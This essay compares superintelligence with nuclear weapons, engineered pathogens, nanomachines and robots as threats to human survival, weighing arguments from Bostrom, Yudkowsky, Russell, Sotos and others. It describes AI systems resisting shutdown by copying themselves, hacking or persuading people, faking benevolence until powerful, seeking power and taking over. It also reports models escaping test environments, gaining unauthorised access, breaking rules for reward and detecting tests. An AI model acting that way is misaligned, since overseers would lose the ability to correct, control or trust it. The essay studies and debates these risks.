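# How superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and robots as a threat to human survival

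## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI system that would greatly outperform people at almost everything. Many AI researchers think it could end humanity, and they usually compare it to nuclear weapons to convey how serious the danger is. Other writers compare it to engineered pathogens, microscopic machines that copy themselves, or ordinary robots.

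The comparison is awkward because a warhead or a virus does damage, while a superintelligence would make plans and still need a warhead, a virus or something else to carry them out. People disagree about how much this difference matters and, often without noticing, about what would count as the end of humanity.

### Extinction, lost potential and catastrophe

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by their scope (how many people they threaten) and their intensity (how badly those people would fare). Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is either endurable (the victims can recover) or terminal (they die or suffer irreversible harm). A genocide is local and terminal, while a world war fought with conventional weapons is global but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. An existential risk is global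 and terminal. It threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

That definition covers both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they might have become. Bostrom's example of the second is a primitive society of survivors who never regain present technology, perhaps because their ancestors used up the coal, oil and ores that were easy to reach. A global catastrophe is less severe than either, since it kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover.

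Much of the argument about nuclear war comes from mixing these up. Someone who says such a war could destroy civilisation and someone who replies that it would not kill everyone may both be right. Bostrom lists all-out nuclear war among his extinction scenarios but grants that people might survive it. He denies that a smaller exchange between India and Pakistan would be an existential risk.

A superintelligent machine that killed every human and carried on would itself be intelligent life from Earth, so on a strict reading of Bostrom's wording it would not have annihilated such life. Bostrom still lists this case under extinction, and nearly everyone in the later debate means human extinction. It therefore makes sense to define an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

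The word "risk" also misleads people about probability, because calling something an existential risk describes how bad the outcome would be, not how likely it is. Bostrom names the first test of an atomic bomb as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but Bostrom counts a danger as a risk as long as the people facing it cannot rule it out. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* stresses instead that Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and other physicists took the fear seriously and calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself. The test went ahead three years after the question first came up. If this account is right, the risk had mostly gone by the day of the test, even in Bostrom's subjective sense.

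### Superintelligence and the words around it

Bostrom later defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" excludes narrow systems, meaning software that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains. For example, a chess program can beat every grandmaster but be unable to plan a dinner. "Greatly" excludes human-level AI, a system about as able as a competent person in every domain, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

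Press coverage tends to blur these distinctions. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, treats superintelligence and AGI as the same thing, and NDTV describes superintelligence as the point at which AI's capabilities exceed human intelligence. A reader could therefore assume, without the separate argument this would need, that any AI slightly smarter than a person can do whatever people fear from superintelligence.

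Today's systems are not superintelligent, although some of what they do is alarming. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Yet the people who warn most loudly about extinction do not claim that these models could cause it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stresses in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, that the existential fear does not concern current systems. He and others worry about what comes next, in particular an intelligence explosion, which is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next.

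An agent is a system that chooses its actions in pursuit of a goal and changes them when circumstances change. A commuter who finds the bridge closed and takes the tunnel instead is an agent. Bombs and viruses are not agents in this sense, although mutation and natural selection can alter a virus.

An effector is anything through which a mind changes the world. In CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*, Coxon points out that people already connect ChatGPT to household devices such as light bulbs. A connected bulb is a weak effector. Laboratories, factories, weapons and computer networks are stronger ones. Words are effectors too, provided that somebody acts on them. In zachod.pl's *Eksperci ostrzegają przed utratą kontroli nad sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton says that systems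 more intelligent than people could do harm just by manipulating them.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals other than those its makers or users intended. Coxon then asked his interviewer to imagine that the AI refuses to turn on the light. He gave no reason for the refusal, but one could be that the owner has told the system to keep the electricity bill as low as possible, and leaving the light off saves electricity. The system would be following an instruction that left out most of what the owner wanted, without malice or malfunction. Bostrom's 2002 version differs mainly in the power of the machine. Somebody asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He describes the makers' mistake as letting a subgoal (get more computing power) become a final goal.

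### The other technologies

Nuclear weapons release energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei. A large nuclear war could also cause nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities rises into the upper atmosphere, cools the climate and makes crops fail. Nine states have nuclear weapons.

Engineered pathogens are viruses or other microbes that people have altered, for instance to spread more easily or kill more often. The techniques exist. Bostrom cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice and produced a mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones. But no publicly known pathogen could kill all humans.

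Self-replicating nanomachines, which nobody has built, would be robots the size of bacteria that make copies of themselves out of dirt or living matter, so their numbers could grow exponentially.

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them. Ordinary robots run on software without superhuman intelligence. Millions exist, mostly in factories and warehouses, and some carry weapons, but they cannot build their successors without human help.

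### How the comparison arose

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) made an early and influential grouping of these threats. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, put robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology together because their products could copy themselves. He contrasted them with nuclear weapons, which had required, at least for a time, rare raw materials and closely guarded information. He argued that the newer technologies would require only knowledge, so a small group or a single person could cause the kind of disaster that only a state could once cause.

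Superintelligence has no separate place in this scheme. Joy first became alarmed in 1998, after talking with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and his alarm grew when he read the roboticist Hans Moravec. Moravec expected superior robots to outcompete people for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. The robots Joy feared were therefore very intelligent as well as self-copying, and his essay does little to separate the dangers of these two properties.

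Bostrom lists scenarios for sudden human extinction, roughly from most to least probable. The first is the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and the second is nuclear war. The third is that humanity lives in a computer simulation and somebody shuts it down. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, followed by a genetically engineered biological agent and an accident with nanomachines. Physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming are lower on the list. He mentions robots of roughly human intelligence only in a footnote, where he calls the chance that they exterminate humanity in a conventional war extremely small.

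He offered the order as a basis for discussion, and it reflects what people knew in 2002. He wrote that superintelligence might annihilate humankind, "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". The two sides still disagree mainly about whether to grant that assumption.

For some years this was a subject for philosophers and a few worried technologists. Concern about it became a public position of the AI industry on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. The one-sentence statement holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic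 also signed, but leaders from Meta did not.

The sentence claims less than its reputation suggests, since it calls for priority without giving a probability or a mechanism. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the text beneath it said that the danger would come from "advanced, future AI systems".

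Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, judges that the nuclear analogy then became the dominant one, ahead of more than fifty others, from electricity to contact with extraterrestrials. She cites a 2024 report to the United States Congress that recommended a programme to acquire advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. She finds the analogy useful where it draws attention to the power of single individuals, such as a president who can order a launch or a chief executive who can release a model. But she notes that a warhead kills directly, while the harm from a released model comes later, when people misuse it. This concern about human misuse would apply even if nobody ever built a superintelligence.

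Coxon's resignation brought the dispute to a mass audience. He was 27 and had spent three years on research at OpenAI and then Anthropic when he announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views two days later, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). NDTV reports that during those two days he said on Fox News that "we know how to control nuclear weapons" and "we don't yet know how to control AI."

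He was talking about future systems. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he says "there's no risk of extinction" at present, because current models are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent and admitted that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

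Forlini, one of Coxon's critics, complained that he offered no documents, no example of negligence and no project that anybody could shut down. This is a fair criticism of what he said about the companies' conduct. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he says in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared what the pressure to race would do later. But his remark about control was a claim about the state of knowledge, and Hubinger's admission is decent evidence for it, because Hubinger's job is to find the missing plan.

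The other critics doubted the danger itself. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and called them science fiction. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that the situation was "still controllable" and the percentages "absolutely unscientific". Hinton partly agrees with Abbass about the percentages. He shares Coxon's fear but says that nobody can reliably estimate the probability. Coxon has conceded that specific scenarios are very difficult to convey. This is a gap in his case, because not knowing how to control something does not by itself show that it could kill everyone.

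The nuclear part of his remark drew less notice but is also open to doubt. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне*, a Bulgarian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* analysis, warns that the analogy can make the record of nuclear control look better than it was.

Asked how an out-of-control AI might threaten human survival, Russell told AFP that it could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or persuade people to start a nuclear war, perhaps by hacking into early-warning systems. In these scenarios, robots and nuclear weapons are the means by which AI causes harm. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that present AI systems could help to start such a war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information during a crisis.

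The comparison depends on whether a technology without superior intelligence can end humanity, and on what superior intelligence would add. If the weapons alone could end humanity, superintelligence is one more way of setting them off, and perhaps not the most likely. If they would leave survivors, much depends on whether something smarter than the survivors would then look for them.

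## The view that superintelligence is a different kind of threat

Some people think superintelligence is a different kind of threat from anything humanity has built before because it would act, whereas a weapon only has effects. Bostrom (2009) writes that nanotechnology might allow people to create weapons far more destructive than hydrogen bombs. Of superintelligent machines, he writes that "their actions" could determine what future humanity has and whether it has one at all.

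People who hold this view argue that humans dominate other species because of their general intelligence, and that something more intelligent could choose its own weapons and invent new ones. Almost any goal, they say, would give it reasons to gather power and avoid being switched off, and it could destroy humanity in the process without hating anybody.

The best-known defenders of this view are Bostrom, Russell, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) applies the view to the rivalry between the United States and China. MIRI expects disaster unless the methods for building AI change a great deal, while Rendall and colleagues say that it is far from certain.

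### Where human power came from

Yudkowsky (2006), a draft of the chapter published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), sets out the first step. He points out that early humans had no impressive claws, teeth or armour, and that nothing about them would have suggested their descendants would one day drive tanks. They defeated lions and wolves by inventing ways of fighting that the animals could not copy. Yudkowsky argues against the claim that intelligence is no match for a gun on the grounds that intelligence produced guns.

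Yudkowsky uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to handle a very wide range of mental tasks, which people share and lizards lack. It includes persuasion, planning and leadership as well as mathematics. He thinks the word misleads people because it makes them picture Einstein, or a poor professor with a high IQ. IQ tests measure differences between people, and on a scale from an amoeba to a human, he says, the distance between the village idiot and Einstein is a small dot.

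None of this shows that machines can get far beyond the dot, but MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) gives several reasons to think they can. One is that the birth canal limited the size of the human brain, since a much wider canal would have made it hard to walk upright. By contrast, giving an AI system ten times as much computing power can be as simple as connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also cites the board game Go, in which programs went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

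Go is an easier case, however, because its rules never change and a program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. It could not rehearse a takeover of the world that many times. Bengio, who later signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, speculated in 2015 that every form of intelligence might run into a "wall of complexity", which could partly explain why animals with bigger brains than humans are not smarter. Nobody has shown that such a wall exists, or that it lies just above human level, where it would need to be to protect people from superintelligence.

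Bostrom and Russell both illustrate the danger with gorillas, whose future depends more on what people do than on what gorillas do. Russell calls this the gorilla problem. The underlying claim is that people control other species largely because people are more intelligent. Vold and Harris (2021) quote both writers in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, a survey of the main arguments, but treat this claim as a supposition.

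That caution seems right. Humans are the only known species to have taken over the planet by thinking, and they also had hands, language, large groups and knowledge built up over thousands of generations. A clever person alone in a forest, with none of that inheritance, would do badly against wolves. Yudkowsky can answer that language and cooperation are products of intelligence, and that an AI system trained on human writing would start with much of the inheritance. But the human rise also took a very long time, and we can't tell from the comparison how long a machine would need.

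The comparison with gorillas is good evidence that a less intelligent species can lose control of its future, but weaker evidence that it would then die out. People have destroyed much of the gorillas' habitat and could kill those that remain, but gorillas still exist.

### Tools and agents

A bomb's makers decide in advance how it will do harm, so anyone who understands blast, heat, radiation and soot knows roughly what a defence has to deal with. But a highly intelligent agent could switch methods when a defence worked, and it might invent ones nobody had thought of.

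This is why defenders of the view are unimpressed when someone examines each means a superintelligence might use and finds that none could wipe out humanity. A careful list of weapons drawn up in 1900 would have left out nuclear bombs and computer viruses, and today's list may have similar gaps.

It also lets them answer the complaint that they cannot describe how the end would come, a difficulty Coxon admitted. Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He can predict that they will arrive at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. He calls the friend an optimisation process, meaning a system that reliably steers events towards a small set of outcomes. The outcome of such a process can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to it.

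The example is persuasive, but it depends on the passenger knowing where his friend is trying to go and that there is a road to the airport. Nobody knows the equivalent facts about superintelligence. To predict human extinction in the same way, one would need to know that the system's goal leads to extinction and that the physical world contains a route the system could find and follow. The rest of the argument tries to establish the first point. Many sceptics doubt the second, and reasoning about goals cannot settle it.

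Rendall and colleagues draw on the difference between tools and agents to answer the suggestion that people could just switch off a superintelligence. Being switched off would defeat almost any aim it might have, so it would have a strong incentive to prevent that. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, hack into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade people to leave it running. They also quote a suggestion by Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risk, that it could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them dominate the world. They compare people who hope to control a superintelligence to small children who hope to control an adult.

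Humanity has faced hostile agents before. Governments choose their means, adapt to defences and invent weapons, and humanity has lived for decades with several that have nuclear arsenals. But governments consist of people, who are about as intelligent as their enemies and who need air and food, so a ruler who made the planet uninhabitable would die with everyone else. A superintelligence might be far more intelligent than its opponents and might not need air or food. The argument therefore depends largely on its first step, because agency makes a system a different kind of threat mainly if the system is also much more capable than everyone who would oppose it.

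### Why harmless goals could lead to a search for power

Vold and Harris use the language of motives only to describe the strategies an AI system follows, much as a chess player says that the computer "wants" to castle. An AI system can have a goal in this sense without feeling a desire.

Suppose a company builds a very capable system and gives it the goal of making rainfall forecasts as accurate as possible, everywhere and permanently. More weather stations and computers would improve the forecasts, so the system has a reason to acquire money to buy them. It also has a reason to stop its owners from switching it off or setting it to forecast traffic instead, because either would make the rainfall forecasts worse. Acquiring money and resisting its owners are instrumental goals, which nobody asked it to pursue but which help it achieve its final goal. Much the same instrumental goals appear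 if the final goal is curing cancer or, in Bostrom's well-known example, making paperclips.

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of this argument in 2008. All computation and physical action use space, time, matter and energy, so having more of these helps with almost any goal. Self-improvement also helps, because a better planner is more likely to achieve its goals. Omohundro called tendencies such as seeking resources and self-improvement "basic drives" and said that advanced AI systems would have them "unless explicitly counteracted".

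People who repeat the argument often drop that last condition, but it matters. The rainfall system seeks more resources because its goal has no end. If the company had asked only for tomorrow's rainfall in Leeds, and the system counted its work as finished at midnight, a second data centre would be of little use to it. Defenders can answer that a system can rarely be completely certain it has succeeded, so even a limited task may give it reason to check again. That is possible, but it would push the system to seek resources much less strongly than an endless goal would. Vold and Harris also describe a stranger case, taken from the mathematician Olle Häggström, in which a system's final goal turns out to be meaningless and its instrumental goals might become pointless as well.

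Seizing resources is also risky as long as people can fight back. A system that its owners could easily shut down might do best by behaving well. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) warn that an unsafe AI might imitate a benevolent one until it became powerful, because people would destroy it if they knew its goals. If they are right, we can learn little from a weak system's good behaviour about what a strong one would do. But then good and bad behaviour are both compatible with the theory, and it is hard to see what observation from outside the system could count against the theory.

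Rendall and colleagues add a reason to expect AI to seek power that does not depend on how a machine reasons about its goals. Leaders are likely to demand AI that serves their own interests, and states that want more international influence are likely to commission the most powerful systems. States that do not try to accumulate power tend to lose influence to those that do. Some of the power-seeking would therefore come from the leaders and states that commission the AI. This argument seems more plausible to me than the purely theoretical one because it requires no guess about alien minds, but it is about states and would apply in some form to any powerful military technology.

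### Harm without hatred

Vold and Harris quote the physicist Stephen Hawking on why a superintelligence could harm people without malice, as do Rendall and colleagues. In his example, someone in charge of a hydroelectric project does not hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, the ants will drown.

Yudkowsky and colleagues justify the comparison by arguing that human survival requires scarce resources for which an AI system might have other uses. They imagine superintelligent systems, with access to data networks and autonomous robots, harvesting all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy. If the systems could better advance their goals by using that energy for something other than keeping people alive, people would probably die.

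Russell gives an example that involves no competition. People ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It develops an extremely fast catalyst, and the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, so everyone slowly suffocates. As with the light left off to save electricity, the instruction omitted something people take for granted.

A superintelligence might also kill people because they could get in its way. It does not seem to need consciousness for this, just as nobody thinks a chess program must be conscious to capture a piece that threatens its king. Vold and Harris suggest otherwise, arguing that a deliberate decision by an AI to wipe out humanity to prevent any interference with its plans would require something like consciousness. Rendall and colleagues, more convincingly, call the idea that only a conscious AI could be dangerous a common misconception.

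Other critics think it absurd that something so intelligent would do something so stupid. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore calls this the "fallacy of dumb superintelligence". The writer Michael Chorost argues that by the time an AI could imagine covering the Earth in solar panels, it would know that doing so was wrong. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger expects a superintelligence to be better than people at moral reasoning, and therefore benevolent.

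Bostrom replies with the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A confidence trickster may understand his victims' wishes perfectly and use that understanding to rob them. Similarly, Russell's machine could know that people want to breathe and still care only about the acidity of the sea. Chorost and Metzinger must also assume that anyone who sees what is right will do it, a claim philosophers have never agreed on.

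But the thesis implies that intelligence guarantees neither good goals nor bad ones. When Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which steps of his argument he denied, Caplan (2016) readily agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", though he found the rest of Yudkowsky's wording too full of jargon to judge. Someone can accept that AIs are not automatically nice and still think disaster unlikely.

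### From "could" to "would"

Vold and Harris found that people rarely write the whole argument down, so they did it themselves. Their version has four premises:

1. It is possible to build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over all other forms of intelligence.
2. If an AI system has such an advantage over human intelligence, people may not be able to control it.
3. An AI system's intelligence is logically independent of its goals.
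4. AI systems are likely to converge on instrumental goals that conflict with human interests.

The first two premises imply that people could build a system they cannot control. Adding the third implies that this system could have goals that do not match human values, and adding the fourth implies that it could threaten humanity's existence.

The argument depends on what "decisive strategic advantage" means. Bostrom uses the phrase for an advantage large enough to achieve complete domination of the world, which makes the second premise almost true by definition and leaves the first as the one that needs defending. Vold and Harris use it for abilities well above human level in the relevant domains, which makes the first premise easier to accept, but the second then needs much more support. They point to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves that its own engineers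 had not foreseen and struggled to interpret. But people could still have unplugged AlphaGo, and being unable to predict a system is different from being unable to stop it. Readers who confuse the two meanings of "decisive strategic advantage" will miss the hardest step in the argument.

The conclusion is also only about what is possible. Vold and Harris judge the risk to be very improbable, and they say it depends on assumptions about what an advanced system would be motivated to do and how far it could change the physical world.

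Yudkowsky described the same gap in 2006 and called it the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that does not show the future will be full of them, because the superintelligence would also have to want to bake them. He applied this to his own side. People who argue against building a powerful AI because it could wipe out humanity leave out the premise that it would choose to. People who promise that AI will cure diseases make the same mistake.

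Defenders try to fill the gap by appealing to instrumental goals and to a claim about how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, developers reward a system for behaving as they want. Rendall and colleagues stress that developers learn from this what the system does but very little about why. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour during training, and some would produce very different behaviour once circumstances changed. Similarly, a student who loves chemistry and one who only wants good marks may hand in identical homework for years.

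This is a strong reason to doubt that developers know what goals they are creating. MIRI goes further, arguing that a superintelligence is "very likely" to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build one with anything like present methods and understanding. To reach that conclusion, one has to assume that only a small share of the goals training might produce are safe for people. That may be true of all conceivable goals, but training does not pick from those at random, since developers reject systems that behave badly and use human writing and human judgements throughout. I can't see how anyone could be very confident about whether this narrows the range enough.

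Rose Hadshar came to a similar view when she reviewed the evidence in 2023. Rendall and colleagues quote her conclusion that it was hard to be "extremely confident" either that misaligned power-seeking posed a large existential risk or that it posed none. Since then, AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of reward, and the newest can often tell when someone is testing them. These findings support the claim that training can produce behaviour nobody intended, and they make good test results less reassuring. They are much less relevant to whether a superintelligence could overcome all resistance.

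The step from AI systems gaining power to people losing it needs evidence of its own. The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes the two in a 2025 paper on AI takeover, and asks what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. A company can acquire a good deal of power without taking away everybody else's, and an AI system might do the same if it needed people's cooperation.

The political scientist James Fearon has a more basic doubt: he asks how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is true, although many other things that were hard to conceive of have never existed. They base their case for action on the stakes, arguing that it would be foolish to ignore such a danger even if fears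 of it are probably unfounded, and one can accept this argument without accepting MIRI's forecast.

### What nuclear weapons and superintelligence share

Vold and Harris divide the dangers of AI into the control problem, an arms race and the use of AI as a weapon. They see only the control problem as new and the other two as largely familiar from nuclear weapons.

An arms race could lead to war if one government attacked because it feared that another was about to gain a lasting technological lead. AI might also help a country find its enemy's missile submarines, which are supposed to survive a first strike and guarantee retaliation. If leaders thought their submarines were no longer safe, they might feel pressure to launch early in a crisis. This could happen even if the AI did not work, because deterrence depends on what each side believes about the other. In either case, the war would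 be between people, and the deaths would come from nuclear weapons.

Vold and Harris treat AI weapons in much the same way. A malicious person might use AI to design a virus or hack a missile system, in which case AI is one of several causes of the harm. They also consider Hinton's fear that killer drones could "somehow" learn to operate without their controllers and go on a rampage. The kind of threat this poses depends on how it happens. It is ordinary human misuse if someone has hacked the drones, but it is the control problem if the drones' software has made itself far more intelligent, acquired its own goals and is using the drones to pursue them.

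Rendall and colleagues reach nearly the same division from international relations. They warn that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of the system it built. States have faced the first two dangers in earlier arms races. The third is different because a nuclear arsenal gives its owner power, but if a state won this race with a misaligned system, the system might dominate the world instead of the state.

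Some earlier technologies could also get out of control. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory may be impossible to recall, and Joy was already worried about self-replicating machines for this reason. Unlike these earlier threats, a superintelligence could anticipate attempts to recapture it and plan a way round them.

### Losing control without an attack

The danger described so far is a system that takes power, perhaps suddenly. Other writers think people could lose control slowly, without an attack or any single system trying to rule.

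The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. In the decisive kind, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, a very powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption. Each harm might be survivable alone, but together they could weaken a society's institutions until a shock it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

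In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues describe a somewhat different process. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI systems do these jobs better and more cheaply, each company and ministry has a reason to give them more of the work. Once the state no longer depends on its citizens' work, they lose much of their influence over it, even if nobody planned that result, and they may be unable to reverse decisions that once seemed sensible.

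This version makes fewer assumptions about machines. It does not require an intelligence explosion or a system that can defeat the world's armies, and it relies little on instrumental goals. Vold and Harris also note that AI could escape human control without being superintelligent, since people have their own incentives to keep improving it. Rendall and colleagues warn that competition between states could end in catastrophe even if each system did exactly what its owners wanted.

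A superintelligence that took control but left people alive could still be an existential risk in Bostrom's sense if the loss of control were permanent. In 2002, Bostrom put the permanent enslavement of a people in the same class of risk as genocide. Nuclear weapons can ruin a civilisation, but they cannot take over all its decisions while leaving its cities and population intact.

It is doubtful that the loss of control would be permanent, since people have lost control of their governments many times and have often won it back. Defenders answer that earlier rulers depended on the people they ruled, so strikes, mutinies and tax revolts could hurt them, whereas a strike might not hurt a government that ran on AI. This is a good reply if AI replaces nearly all human work, including policing and soldiering. If it replaces only most of it, people keep some leverage, and the process may stop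 or reverse when enough of them dislike where it is heading.

Slow disempowerment would not necessarily kill anyone. People might live comfortably for centuries under institutions they no longer controlled. But their survival would depend on those institutions continuing to set aside land, energy and food for them, much as gorillas depend on people to leave them some forest.

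## The view that the danger lies in the weapons, whoever controls them

Some people accept that a superintelligence could be dangerous but think weapons are the more urgent worry, because the weapons and people who might use them already exist. They argue that the deaths would come from the weapons, so it matters much less whether a dictator, a terrorist or a machine controls them.

Sotos (2021), a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, states this view most bluntly in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*. He thinks concern about superintelligence does harm by drawing attention and money away from the threat of engineered plagues.

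### Minds and effectors

An intelligence that can neither communicate with the outside world nor move anything in it can hurt nobody, so Sotos argues that any harm from a superintelligence would have to come through its effectors. Effectors can also be devastating with no intelligence behind them, like the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs or the smallpox that ravaged the Aztecs.

His best example is Stalin, who was not superintelligent but controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed a million people in 1937 and 1938. He says that Stalin, with the same brain, could not have done this in Switzerland.

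That is true, but Stalin got control of the security apparatus by outmanoeuvring his rivals, using the kind of planning and persuasion that Yudkowsky counts as intelligence. The example therefore supports both sides, because it shows that an ordinary mind can do enormous harm with a powerful effector and that a politically skilled mind can acquire one.

Nobody would build a superintelligence that could not communicate, because it would be useless, but Sotos does not rely on isolation. He wants people to assume the worst about any mind, human or artificial, and to limit what it could do with the weapons, laboratories and infrastructure within its reach. The United States has worked for decades to stop unauthorised people from launching its nuclear weapons, and he wants similar care taken with the food, water and energy systems that now depend on the internet. The policy is attractive because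 it offers some protection against people as well as machines, and nobody has to work out what a superintelligence would want before adopting it.

Sotos also thinks people will get to the deadliest weapons before a superintelligence does. Bostrom once described a superintelligence that designs a plague and tricks people into making it. Sotos finds the story consistent but thinks it is misguided to worry about it today, because malicious people could use narrow AI systems to design a similar microbe sooner. He reasons that a superintelligence would have to be extremely good at biology, so software that is extremely good at biology must come first.

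Programs that predict protein shapes fit this pattern. But the order is not guaranteed, because developers can also build one general system that improves at biology along with everything else, as chatbots more or less have. If that continues, there may be little time between the first software that could help design a plague and the first that could plan its release.

### The lifetime of a civilisation

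Sotos turns his argument into a formula. Suppose that N actors could each end civilisation and that each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The chance that one of them refrains for a year is 1 − P. If they act independently, the chance that all of them refrain for y years is (1 − P) multiplied by itself N × y times. The median lifetime of the civilisation is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half:

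median lifetime = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. When P is small, the answer is close to 0.69 divided by N × P, so doubling either the number of dangerous actors or the danger from each halves the median lifetime.

In his main example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in a given year. Civilisation's median lifetime is therefore 231 years. He then adds a superintelligence, which he first assumes is exactly as dangerous as one biologist. This shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median would be 23 years, and adding the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

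The loss shrinks roughly with the square of N, so he says a superintelligence arriving in a world full of dangerous people might hardly matter.

Sotos uses "ending civilisation" to mean either extinction or a collapse in which humanity loses most of its technology, even if the survivors' descendants eventually recover. The formula does not show whether the weapons could kill everyone.

### How dangerous is one superintelligence?

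The figure of 28 days comes from giving the superintelligence a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation. Almost no one who fears superintelligence would accept so low a number, and Sotos tries larger ones. If the superintelligence were 100 times as dangerous as a biologist, its arrival would equal adding 100 biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". By his formula, that would shorten the median by about seven and a half years.

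He then considers a far more dangerous machine. In a 2008 survey, researchers on existential risk put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5 percent. To be generous, he raises this to 5 percent per year, which makes the machine 50,000 times as dangerous as a biologist. Adding this machine to the 3,000 biologists reduces the median lifetime from 231 years to about 13.

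Even 5 percent a year may not be so generous. Survey respondents had to allow for the possibility that nobody would build a superintelligence before 2100, but the formula requires the yearly danger from one that already exists and is hostile. Someone who thought such a machine had an even chance of ending civilisation each year would get a median of about one year. The formula works out the consequences of whatever value of P a person already believes, so it is not evidence that superintelligence is unimportant.

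One of Sotos's own examples shows this. He counts 2,755 people and families with at least a billion dollars, which might be enough to pay for a civilisation-ending plague. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating one, civilisation's median lifetime would be 251 years, but it would fall to 4.2 years if just one of them had a 15 percent chance instead.

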